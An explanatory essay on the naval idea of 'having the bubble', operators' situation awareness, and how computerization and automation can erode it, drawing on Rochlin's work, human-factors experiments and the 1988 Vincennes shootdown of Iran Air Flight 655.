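# "Losing the bubble": how operators lose their picture of a situation when work is computerized

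## What does it mean to "have the bubble"?

In the United States Navy, an officer who "has the bubble" keeps in mind a single, current picture of the ship's whole situation that is good enough to act on. The phrase is mainly associated with the room from which a crew fights its ship, called the Combat Information Center, or the Combat Decision Center on an aircraft carrier. The Tactical Action Officer (TAO) there uses radar tracks, console operators' reports, outside intelligence, the readiness of the ship's weapons and the location of its own aircraft to work out what is happening and what to do next. An officer who "loses the bubble" no longer has that picture but is still responsible for what the ship does.

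Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training who studied large technical organizations at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the phrase in his book *Trapped in the Net* (1997). In *Losing/having the bubble* (2009), the linguist Arnold Zwicky quotes the book's definition, which describes a mental map that lets officers combine sensor data, combat status and the state of the weapons into "a single picture of the ship's overall situation and operational status". Rochlin argued in the book that computerization can weaken operators' hold on this picture, partly because computers and networks speed work up until no spare time is left. He called this "slack consumption" in Salon's *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (1997).

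### Where the phrase comes from

The usual explanation is that the phrase comes from submarines. A submarine's inclinometer, a curved tube of liquid with an air bubble inside, works much like a carpenter's level and shows how steeply the boat points up or down, which the crew cannot really tell without it. A former nuclear submariner who commented on Zwicky's post said that at a steep enough angle, the bubble slips into a small loop at the end of the tube, and the instrument shows nothing more until someone removes and resets it. A retired surface officer in the same thread had always heard that the phrase came from submarines and that surface crews adopted it for any loss of orientation. According to a submariner's glossary, Jalopnik's *Even More Wacky Submarine Terms You Never Knew You Wanted To Know*, submarines now use digital inclinometers, but the word "bubble" is still in use.

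The story is plausible but thinly documented. In 2009 Zwicky found none of these uses in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, and his readers offered rival origins. Some pointed to a cockpit instrument, though another reader objected that it contains a solid ball and no bubble. Air Force navigators remembered a bubble in the sextant they used for sighting stars. In *Lose the Bubble*, the hosts of A Way with Words, a radio programme on language, trace the expression to at least the 1950s, first in aircraft and soon after in submarines. The only printed use that Zwicky's readers could date was in John Winton's comic novel *Down the Hatch* (1961). One reader recalled that a submarine captain in the novel says "lose the bubble" as an order to dive hard. The figurative meaning varies even among submariners. SAOC Central's glossary entry *Bubble* defines it as staying calm under trying conditions,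 which is different from keeping a picture of the situation.

The evidence is a little better for the meaning Rochlin gave the phrase. One of Zwicky's commenters served on a destroyer in the mid-1970s and often heard the phrase used that way there. This is one person's memory, but it places the usage in ships' operations rooms about ten years before the Berkeley researchers arrived.

### The Berkeley researchers at sea

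Rochlin learned the phrase from sailors. In the mid-1980s he, the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organizational researcher Karlene Roberts began studying what they came to call high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous and complex operations with very few serious failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. The Berkeley group looked for organizations that seemed to be exceptions. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, and began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. They soon replaced formal interviews and questionnaires, which require researchers to already know roughly what to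 ask, with intensive case studies.

For the carrier study, members of the group followed *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported that the ships worked even though almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so, no manual explained how a ship's many tasks fitted together, and probably no single person knew them all.

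Part of their answer was constant cross-checking. A cable stops each aircraft that lands on a carrier, and before the landing the crew must set four separate engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings go out. By April 1987 *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. The researchers saw similar cross-checking in the operations center, which their article calls the Combat Direction Center. Relatively junior officers made crucial decisions there, senior officers looked on even in calm periods, and a number of people were "just watching", keeping track of one another's jobs.

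The main text of that article never mentions the bubble. Two years later, the phrase was the subtitle of Roberts and Rousseau's *Research in nearly failure-free, high-reliability organizations* (1989), published in an engineering management journal. The paper is about how outside researchers gain access to a nuclear plant or a carrier, frame a problem, collect and interpret data, and report back to their hosts. It helped bring the phrase into scholarship, but it reports no experiment on what officers have in their heads.

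The group ran no such experiment, which limits what the fieldwork can support. The researchers watched officers build and use a picture, and heard what they called it. They did not test how accurate the picture was, or compare ships whose officers had it with ships whose officers lacked it. Roberts adds that research of this kind mostly selects organizations because they already look reliable, so it cannot show that the habits found there produced the reliability. She also notes that the group studied subunits, such as flight operations, and may have missed causes elsewhere in the Navy. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, a paper on the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, says that the team saw the carriers' operations center during realistic training and combat exercises but never during real or potential hostilities. The bubble is best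 read as a careful description of skilled work, and its effect on safety is still to be shown.

### Building the picture and keeping it

The same paper by Rochlin explains why the Navy gives the job to the TAO. A modern warship faces threats from hundreds of miles around, in the air, on the surface and under water, and they can develop very fast. The captain also has to think about the ship's safety, its relation to other ships and the demands of higher command, so the TAO directs the fighting. On the carriers that Rochlin observed, the technical systems mainly fed information to this officer, who had to absorb it, judge the current threat and place it in space and time.

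Building this picture takes a while, even for people who know the equipment. In the passage that Zwicky quotes, Rochlin says his group was surprised to find that experienced officers who dropped in on the operations center did not try to assess the ship's overall status from a casual visit. They could presumably read every screen in the room, but they had missed the preceding hour, so they didn't know which contacts were new, which reports had already proved false, or what the captain was worried about. The officer on watch has to make the connections between the parts that the displays show.

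New reports then keep changing what the old ones mean. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three naval officers writing in the Navy's professional journal *Proceedings*, describe a scenario in which a carrier group is moving in secret and every sign suggests that the risk of detection is falling. A chat message reports that two commanders have lost their protected satellite voice circuits. A destroyer out in front immediately picks up an enemy search radar, and a missile launch warning follows seconds later. The lost circuits alone could be a technical fault, but together with the other two reports they look more like the start of an attack. The group's TAO may have only minutes to decide whether the enemy has found one destroyer or the whole force. An officer with the bubble can revise the picture at that point instead of seeing only three separate messages.

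Rochlin and colleagues describe a habit that probably helps people keep the bubble. Experienced people on the carrier's landing circuits listened for departures from the expected routine and reacted to them almost at once, without following every word of the chatter. This saves attention, but it only works for listeners who already know what to expect, so it helps them maintain a picture of the situation rather than form one.

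### Handing it over, and losing it

Holding all this together is tiring. In the book passage quoted in Zwicky's post, Rochlin writes that "on many ships" operations officers work shifts of no more than two hours. The traditional naval watch lasts four. Nilsson (2014), in *Trapped in the Net*, a republished 1997 review of the book, repeats the two-hour figure as though it were a general rule, but Rochlin is describing practice on many ships, not Navy policy.

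If shifts do last two hours, the picture has to pass from one officer to another twelve times a day. The incoming officer can see the screens at once but takes time to understand the situation. The hosts of *A Way with Words*, discussing how books such as Rochlin's treat the subject, say that the two officers overlap for a time so that one can pass the bubble to the other before leaving. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long this overlap lasts aboard ship or how often it fails. It makes sense, though, because even experienced officers could not pick up the picture on a short visit.

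An officer can lose the bubble without losing any information. The radar still works and the reports still arrive, perhaps faster than before, but the officer can no longer fit them together into a picture. Fatigue, an interruption, or a burst of events too fast for the officer to keep the picture up to date can cause this.

Having a false picture is a different failure from losing the picture. In some ways it is worse, because a person who has lost the picture may notice the confusion and ask for help, while a person with a coherent but mistaken one has no reason to. Nilsson takes an example from Rochlin's book. In 1973 a Libyan airliner strayed off course in a sandstorm, and the Israeli Air Force mistook its flight for an attack and brought it down. The Libyan pilots believed until much too late that they were approaching Cairo. Nilsson concludes that having the bubble does not guarantee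 success. By the definition above, though, neither side had the bubble, because neither picture was good enough to act on, even if it felt to both sides as though they had it.

### One head or many

So far we have described the bubble as something one person holds, but some naval writers doubted that one person could hold enough. *CWC Revisited* (1986), a U.S. Naval Institute article on commanding a battle group, warned that fast modern weapons would cut decision time to tens of minutes, and that "no single brain" could then keep detailed control, however good its staff and decision aids. Rochlin drew nearly the opposite lesson for a single ship, arguing that when threats develop that quickly, the crew cannot safely divide the decision among several people. The two positions are compatible, because a battle group can divide the fight among several commanders while each ship still needs someone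 who can form a complete picture of its own part.

Scholars of organizations moved the idea further toward the group. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) attributed reliable work on flight decks to a "collective mind", a pattern of people acting with careful attention to how their own part fits with everyone else's. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) treated the bubble itself as something a group holds jointly. Computers had linked the people involved since long before these papers. Aoki, who studied the Combat Information Center as a social setting, describes a data system in use since 1962 that officers on different ships use to coordinate their actions.

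A team can know more than any of its members, and the people "just watching" in the carrier's operations center could catch an error that the TAO missed. But people who see the same track on a shared display can still draw different conclusions, and unless someone has the job of reconciling them, the ship has no single picture to act on. From here on, "the picture" means the understanding held by the person who must act, and the team matters for how well it informs and corrects that person.

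### The bubble and situation awareness

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call much of this *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's widely used model divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A TAO notices a new aircraft on the radar, recognizes that it could threaten the ship, and estimates when it will come within range. Separating the levels helps to locate a failure, because an officer may see the aircraft but misjudge where it is going. Experimenters can also test these levels by stopping a simulation, blanking the screens, and asking the operator what was on them and what was about to happen.

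Air traffic controllers speak of having "the picture", which is much the same as having the bubble. The picture is a constantly updated mental model of the aircraft in their airspace, which they use to predict where each one will be.

Everyone in the room has some degree of situation awareness, but in the naval phrase the bubble belongs to a particular person on watch. "Who has the bubble?" ought to have an answer at any moment, including the middle of a handover. The phrase also makes it easy to admit losing track. A Navy veteran who called in to *A Way with Words* had told her friends "I've lost the bubble" when she could no longer follow their plans in a group chat. On watch, saying this would warn everyone nearby that the person in charge needs help or relief. It is much less clear whether officers really say it under pressure. Rochlin and colleagues describe people checking one another's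 work, but nobody announcing that they have lost the picture.

The TAO on those carriers still combined the information personally, with machines supplying it. Much other work has since moved toward *supervisory control*, in which a machine performs the task and a person sets it up, watches it and steps in when necessary. Someone who has only been monitoring automation is less able to take over when it fails, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

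## How does computerization make operators lose the picture?

Air traffic controllers, one of Rochlin's main examples in *Trapped in the Net*, need the picture every minute they work. Each controller keeps the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, safely apart. In the 1990s they did this with a radar display, weather reports, voice contact with pilots and other controllers, and flight strips that recorded each flight's history and planned course, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). Rochlin told Salon that the job was already at the limit of human comprehension. Airlines wanted to fit more flights into the same sky, and automation looked like a way to do it.

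Rochlin's case against this is really several arguments. They rest on different causes, and some hold up much better than others.

### More data and less time

Sensors and networks can deliver more reports than one person can fit together. Each new item takes attention away from connecting the earlier ones, so the operator ends up with many facts but no overall picture of the situation. According to a 1996 review in Publishers Weekly, the book gives the example of pilots who have too much data to interpret in "glass cockpits", where screens have replaced dials.

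This is the weakest of the arguments, because computers can also combine some of the data for the operator. Software can use the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to show how soon they would meet, so the controller does not have to work it out. The National Research Council describes a simulation of Amsterdam airspace in which experienced controllers' workload rose with traffic and fell with each added level of automated help. Designers can often fix this kind of overload, which comes from displays that add data without combining them.

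Rochlin's argument about speed is stronger. He described to Salon how a person acts, the machine responds, and the person has to act again, falling further behind in their thinking each time and never able to call a halt. People lose the slack in which they could catch an error. Faster machines could in principle create more slack, but they don't, Rochlin argues, because expectations speed up too. He once switched on his computer at noon and found an angry message asking why he had not answered an email sent at nine.

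Factories were under pressure to reduce slack long before computers. Rochlin (1989) explains in *The case for experiential knowledge* that in a factory made up of separate workshops, each shop needed spare resources and somewhere to store parts, because the shops worked at uneven rates. Both cost money. The assembly line reduced the need for them by standardizing tasks and scheduling them tightly. Networked computers can standardize and tightly schedule decisions in the same way.

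The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who reviewed the book, accepts part of this argument. He agrees that computerized financial markets can react almost at once to trends that used to take hours or days, which allows some self-feeding crashes that were not possible before. He asks whether this is bad or just new, something that markets and regulators will adjust to. That is a fair question about markets, which can sometimes stop trading, but aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If two aircraft will meet in thirty seconds, a controller who needs a minute to understand the conflict will be too late.

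### Watching instead of doing

When a machine takes over a task, the operator gets less practice at it. Rochlin's 1989 paper is mostly about what operators gain from that practice. He recalls the legendary "old Mike" of the factory floor, who could tell from the sound of a boiler that it was about to break down. People like him had little status, but this hardly mattered while there was time to pass their warnings up the hierarchy.

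Operators of air traffic control, power grids and similar systems told the Berkeley researchers that they feared modernization would take away their spare capacity and their chance to use small errors to learn how to avoid large ones. They would also lack the experience to act on instinct when a complex automated system failed. Nuclear plant operators were already close to this position. They had rarely handled a serious event outside a simulator, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment beyond the rulebook.

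Rochlin concludes from this that errors may become less frequent but are likely to have worse consequences. A serious error can also lead managers to buy more automation to prevent the next one, which leaves operators with even less practice. The paper reports the operators' fears and argues for taking them seriously, but it gives no error rates to show that this was happening. The National Research Council had little doubt that unused skills decay, but noted that nobody knew how fast this happens to controllers.

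Watching a system instead of controlling it can also make even an expert lose the picture within a single shift, whereas skills may take months or years to fade. People are less aware of changes that someone or something else makes than of changes they make themselves, and the Council concluded that making active choices seems to be necessary for remembering the state of a system. A controller who has just turned an aircraft left knows where it is going and why. If software turned it, the controller has to notice the turn and work out the reason.

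Rochlin often describes all this as computers putting "distance" between workers and their tasks. Ladkin finds "having the bubble" a useful phrase but objects that neither Rochlin nor anyone else has defined this distance. His example is the Airbus A320. In a traditional airliner, the thrust lever sets engine thrust, and the pilot has to readjust it whenever the nose goes up or down to hold a given speed. In some of the A320's modes, the lever sets the speed itself and the engines adjust. Speed is what the pilot wanted to control in the first place, so more automation has arguably brought the pilot closer to the task.

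The objection is right, and the argument is better without the word. We can instead ask whether the operator still chooses what to do and sees the result. An A320 pilot who sets a speed does both, but a controller who watches software resolve conflicts doesn't choose what to do and may not see the result either.

Ladkin also objects to the accidents that Rochlin uses. Some are rescues. In one, a crew landed an airliner in Iowa in 1989 after an engine failure had cut its hydraulic lines and left them almost no flight controls. Rochlin sets these beside crashes that people have linked to automation. But at Strasbourg and Bangalore, the presumed causes were confusion about what the automation was doing and poor supervision of it. At Kegworth, in England, the pilots' first action seemed to work, which confirmed a mistaken belief. Ladkin points out that it isn't clear either problem involved weak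 hand-flying. The rescues show that manual skill can save an aircraft, but not that a lack of it caused the crashes, so the claim about lost skill needs other evidence.

### Displays that hide what the machine is doing

The Strasbourg crash fits a different part of Rochlin's argument better. The same autopilot input can mean different things in different modes. According to a presentation by Endsley, the crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots who make this mistake may know exactly where the aircraft is but still predict its path wrongly, because they misunderstand what the autopilot will do next.

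*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) distinguishes being "in the loop", controlling a machine directly, from being "on the loop", supervising it. Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, considers supervising the tricky position, because the supervisor has to know when to intervene and the machine may give no sign. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. Barshi writes that it probably strayed in part because the pilots didn't realize their autopilot was still holding a heading and had never switched to following the planned route.

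Some failures go unnoticed because they are gradual. The National Research Council describes a cruise ship whose satellite navigation lost its sensor input and took the ship slowly off course until it ran aground near Nantucket. Other sources on board would have shown the drift, but the crew didn't check them. Rochlin's 1989 paper quotes a plant manager who found a tank overflowing and told the operator at the computer. The operator answered that "it can't be; the computer says my level is fine".

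An alarm is an obvious remedy, but when hazards are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. The Council gives the example of a warning system that catches 999 of every 1,000 real hazards and gives a false alarm on 5.9 percent of safe occasions. If one occasion in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 occasions include 100 real hazards, and the system catches practically all of them. It also gives about 5,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in sixty is real. Controllers who learn this from experience may start to ignore the alarm, and lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more hazards.

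Ladkin's objections do not refute this mechanism, and his own account of the crashes supports it. But the mechanism is a reason to improve automation more than to reduce it. Barshi wants automation to show its current state, any change it is about to make, and any condition blocking that change. Until designers provide this, he recommends training and "proper paranoia", an expectation that even very reliable systems may do something odd at any minute.

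### Traffic that nobody can handle by hand

Rochlin's most distinctive argument is that automation can take away the room controllers need to recover when they lose the picture, even if they stay skilled and alert and have excellent displays. Today, a controller who loses the picture can press what Salon calls the "pause button" by keeping aircraft on the ground or ordering those in the air to fly holding patterns. This works because there is enough room between the aircraft. Automation that can safely space them more closely lets an airport handle more flights, and airlines and airports will then schedule those flights. If the automation fails, the controller has to take over traffic that is too dense to manage without it.

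Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller can track 12 aircraft unaided and the sector holds 12. Losing the picture after an interruption is unpleasant but manageable, because the controller can stop new arrivals, put a few aircraft into holding patterns and rebuild the picture from the radar.

Suppose that automation allows 20 aircraft into the same sector and then fails. The controller has eight too many, even with a perfect picture. The number of pairs that could come into conflict has risen from 66 to 190, because *n* aircraft form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the controller can send away or hold one aircraft a minute, it will take eight minutes to get down to 12. But if the closer spacing leaves only three minutes before the first pair gets too close, 17 aircraft will still be in the sector when the time runs out.

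The National Research Council reached much the same conclusion in more general terms. It compared the time a controller team needs to recover from a failure with the time the traffic allows. Automation can increase the time needed, because skills fade and controllers have a weaker picture of the situation, and reduce the time available, because traffic is denser. Safety depends on the gap between the two, and if aircraft are close enough together, there is no solution. The Council called its curve for recovery time plausible but hypothetical. As in the example above, the logic is sound, but someone would have to measure the real numbers.

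Having a second automated system take over when the first one fails helps if the two fail independently, but much less if one event can disable both. Such events are hard to foresee. The Council mentions a construction worker who cut the power to New York's radar control facility with a backhoe, and it doubted that any reliability analyst would have predicted this.

Rochlin's remedy was to leave some capacity unused. He told Salon that "we should be sloppier" and that designers should build in a buffer that gives people a chance to think. In the invented sector, if the controller has three minutes and can clear one aircraft a minute, a limit of 15 would leave enough time to get back down to 12. The sector would still handle three more aircraft than it did before automation, though five fewer than the automation could manage. But this means accepting daily delays to guard against a failure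 that may happen once in several years, and airlines with thin profit margins have good reason to resist that.

The pressure to fill the buffer continues. The United States tried to automate air traffic control between 1981 and 1994. Domogala writes in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, that European planners are again relying on automation to solve their capacity problems.

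### What the experiments found

Most experiments have tested the claim that operators lose the picture when they watch instead of doing the work. In a 1995 laboratory study, Endsley and Kiris had people work on a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People's awareness of the situation fell as the automation did more, and it was higher with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation.

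Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, took the question to ten working controllers from the air traffic center in Jacksonville, Florida. They simulated "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes while controllers mostly monitor. There were four conditions:

- Aircraft followed the usual routes and procedures.
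- Aircraft flew direct routes, but pilots needed permission to deviate from them.
- Pilots could deviate without permission if they told the controller.
- Pilots could deviate without telling anyone.

The experimenters froze each run at four random moments and asked the controllers about the traffic. With more free flight, controllers were aware of fewer aircraft and knew less about the ones they remembered, such as which sector each would enter next. In the freest condition they made seven operational errors, the official term for letting aircraft get too close, compared with six in the other three conditions combined. These numbers are too small for a statistical conclusion. The controllers reported no difference in their own performance, although supervisors watching them rated it lower in the two freest conditions. But the controllers did rate their workload higher on two of the three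 measures.

This experiment is good evidence that experienced people can lose part of the picture without realizing how much it affects their work. It is weaker evidence about computers, because pilots rather than software had taken over the decisions. The traffic had also become less predictable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of passive monitoring. The controllers also had no new tools to help them.

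The National Research Council reports a different experiment that tested a partial remedy. People in a flight simulation did several tasks at once while automation monitored the engines. Halfway through, they took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. Afterwards they were about 66 percent better at spotting engine malfunctions that the automation had missed, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. Having people do work that a machine could have done is a small example of the inefficiency Rochlin recommended. The National Research Council similarly recommended that, for highly automated decisions, users be able to adjust how much the automation does.

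In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 laboratory studies that compared degrees of automation (DOA). More automation went with better performance and lower workload while it worked, and with worse performance and awareness when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The rank correlation with the degree of automation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for awareness, so the harms were less consistent than the benefits. The harms were much greater in the few studies where automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions, which fits the idea that operators keep the picture by choosing actions themselves.

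Not every study finds that automation reduces situation awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with thirty people, awareness tended to rise with automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that research on partly automated cars gives mixed results, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

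The most serious challenge comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), in which Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed realistic procedures on a computerized system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, their awareness increased and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot safely extrapolate from one to the other. Most of the pooled studies had used students and fairly simple tasks.

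Some of the objections in Wickens and colleagues' reply are strong, although they were defending their own model. A valve in the plant failed, but the control-room automation never did, and it continued to help the crews deal with the fault. In the awareness test, operators identified which plant readings were important rather than reporting their current values, so they could do well from general knowledge. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to show a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

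The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. If a pilot turns the wrong way while the controller's software keeps working, the controller is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and automation may well help. If the software misses the turn, the controller is closer to the people in the laboratory, who had to take over mental work that a machine had been doing for them. Rochlin was mainly worried about the second case, which the nuclear study did not test.

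## Did computerization contribute to the downing of Iran Air Flight 655?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system that links a warship's radar, displays and anti-aircraft missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly from takeoff, but the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at them. In a paper on the case, Rochlin argued that the way the Navy had computerized the ship contributed to the mistake.

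### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were protecting merchant shipping in the Gulf. At about 9:45 that morning, local time, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate sped towards the boats and opened fire at 10:13. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), used data tapes, logs and testimony to reconstruct what happened next:

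- **10:17.** The Airbus takes off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft share. The *Vincennes*'s radar detects it 47 nautical miles away.
- **10:19.** The ship starts to broadcast warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one. Nobody answers.
- **10:20.** An operator reports a military identification code that the crew associates with F-14s. One of the ship's two main guns jams, and the TAO orders a hard turn at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fall from desks and consoles in the CIC.
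- **10:21.** The ship tells headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. An officer suggests that the aircraft may be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledges him.
- **10:22.** The aircraft passes the 20-mile point, and Rogers holds his fire.
- **10:23.** Late in this minute, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending.
- **10:24.** Five seconds into the minute, he turns the firing key. The missiles reach the airliner 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship.

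The pilot probably never heard the warnings, because he was talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies. Most of the warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The ship's report after the shooting was very different from the data on its own tapes:

| | What the ship reported | What the tapes show |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A military code associated with F-14s | Only the code assigned to Flight 655 |
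| Altitude | 7,800 feet and falling | 12,950 feet and rising at missile launch |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at missile launch |

The equipment contributed to the mistake about the code. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a radar signal with a code. An operator on the *Vincennes* selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection followed the airliner, but the area where his identification equipment was requesting codes stayed over the airport until he moved it by hand. The inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator then attributed the code to the aircraft he had selected.

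The error about the aircraft's altitude was harder to explain. Consoles around the room showed the altitude correctly, but the four large screens that the senior officers used could not show it live. Rogers was following the gunboats on his screen and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. These reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The false reports of a descent reached him only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

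### Did the crew bend the evidence?

The inquiry blamed stress and *scenario fulfilment*, which means unconsciously distorting new evidence to fit a story one already believes. It applied the term mainly to the sailor who kept the air tracks up to date. He had heard the report of the military code and was convinced the aircraft was an F-14. He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself, and by the end he was shouting. The senior air-warfare officer passed the sailor's reports to Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console.

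Recent events and intelligence explain the story. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft.

But several people remembered a descent. Nancy Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, counts five, each at a separate console. She quotes, from Rogers's memoir, a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" that so many experienced people had misread their displays in the same way. This would be a strong objection if they had judged independently, but they may have been hearing the same shouted reports. Memory is also a problem. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the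 inquiry matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Rogers believed that the computers had mixed up two aircraft, and Dotterway's (1992) thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, supports him. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number that the frigate USS *Sides* was using for it. At 10:21 a British warship sent out 4474 over the data link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who then called up the airliner's old number would have got the wrong aircraft.

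The tapes partly support this. An operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when the other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported. But that aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, not 7,800, and the inquiry found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. The mix-up also came too late to explain the F-14 identification, which the crew had already reported at 10:20. It could still explain the reported descent. That would mean the network gave the crew false information, but if the inquiry is right, the computers showed the correct altitude and people failed to take it in.

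### Rochlin's explanation

Rochlin thought the inquiry should have asked why the captain's information was so wrong. Instead, it asked what Navy boards traditionally ask, which is whether the captain acted reasonably on the information he had. Rochlin did not accept stress as an answer, because stress is a normal part of battle and designers have to plan for it. If a ship cannot identify aircraft correctly under stress, it has failed as a weapon, even if every machine on board is working.

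He argued that Aegis had changed the officers' role. On the carriers he had observed, the TAO built the picture from information that machines supplied. On the *Vincennes*, the missile system was at the centre, the TAO had become "an input, not an integrator", and the captain's main job was to authorize or refuse firing.

Rochlin connected this to the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between *control* and *management*. Control requires correct information and a tested model that covers everything that could happen, so that people only have to compare events with the model and correct any deviation. Management means accepting that the model is incomplete and revising it as events unfold, like a baseball outfielder drifting back under a fly ball. He thought the crew had trained for control, and so were ready to run an elaborate system against an enemy but had little practice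 in quickly trying out other explanations of what they saw.

The crew's training record partly supports this. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. According to the inquiry, they told friend from enemy mainly by a secure military code, which an airliner cannot send. The exercise therefore gave them little practice with the problem they met in July. The inquiry recommended that future exercises include targets that fly like airliners.

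The evidence about the TAO supports Rochlin less. The TAO was, as Rochlin says, not putting the whole picture together, because he was directing the gun battle. But Rogers had chosen this arrangement for the Gulf, and had given the air battle to a second officer who also had to keep headquarters informed by radio. The inquiry found that this extra job made it harder for the second officer to judge the aircraft for himself. A captain could have divided the work the same way on a ship with much older equipment. Rochlin also inferred that the bubble mattered little on Aegis cruisers, partly from how little sign of it he found in the inquiry's proceedings. This is weak evidence, since the investigators were not looking for the bubble.

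### The frigate that did not fire

Rochlin mainly compares the *Vincennes* with the *Sides*, which had simpler equipment and was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. He writes that its crew identified the flight as non-hostile "in precisely the same circumstances", seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, gave his account in a 1993 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. He too thought the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged it harmless because it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Some of his crew had worked out from the code that it was an airliner, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit. So the captain of the simpler ship made the right decision despite misidentifying the aircraft, and correct information got lost in his operations room too.

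The two ships' circumstances also differed. The aircraft was flying towards the *Vincennes* but would pass the *Sides*, which was not in a gun battle. Rochlin concedes later in his paper that the *Sides* was a less attractive target and under less pressure. Because of these differences, and because a data link gave Carlson much the same information that Rogers had, the comparison cannot show that Aegis was the deciding factor.

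The captains differed too. A month earlier, Rogers had ordered the *Sides* to move in behind an Iranian warship. Carlson's predecessor had protested, and headquarters told the *Vincennes* to back off. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Rogers created much of his own time pressure on 3 July by running at top speed towards the gunboats for half an hour. Carlson was a public critic of Rogers, and the official inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently. But the inquiry also found that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters, which Rogers continued to deny. Rogers's decisions removed at least some of the crew's slack, and would have done so without computers.

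Carlson's account, however, contains better evidence for the influence of computers than Rochlin's own comparison. When Carlson heard that Rogers meant to fire, he went through his reasoning again and wondered what he had missed. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, so "he must know something I don't know". Carlson was still looking for his own mistake when Rogers fired. According to the inquiry, headquarters also agreed to the attack partly because it trusted Aegis. It had no live data to check the ship's reports against. People elsewhere assumed that a ship with such good computers must be right, even though its crew had misread or ignored those computers.

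### The same mistake without the computers

Ladkin doubts that the technology mattered much, because the Soviet fighter pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 made a very similar mistake with little more than radar and radio. The Soviets took the stray airliner's changes in altitude for evasive manoeuvres, and they rushed the identification because the plane was about to leave their airspace. The crew of the *Vincennes* had far more evidence that their target was harmless, and Ladkin wonders why the extra evidence didn't help.

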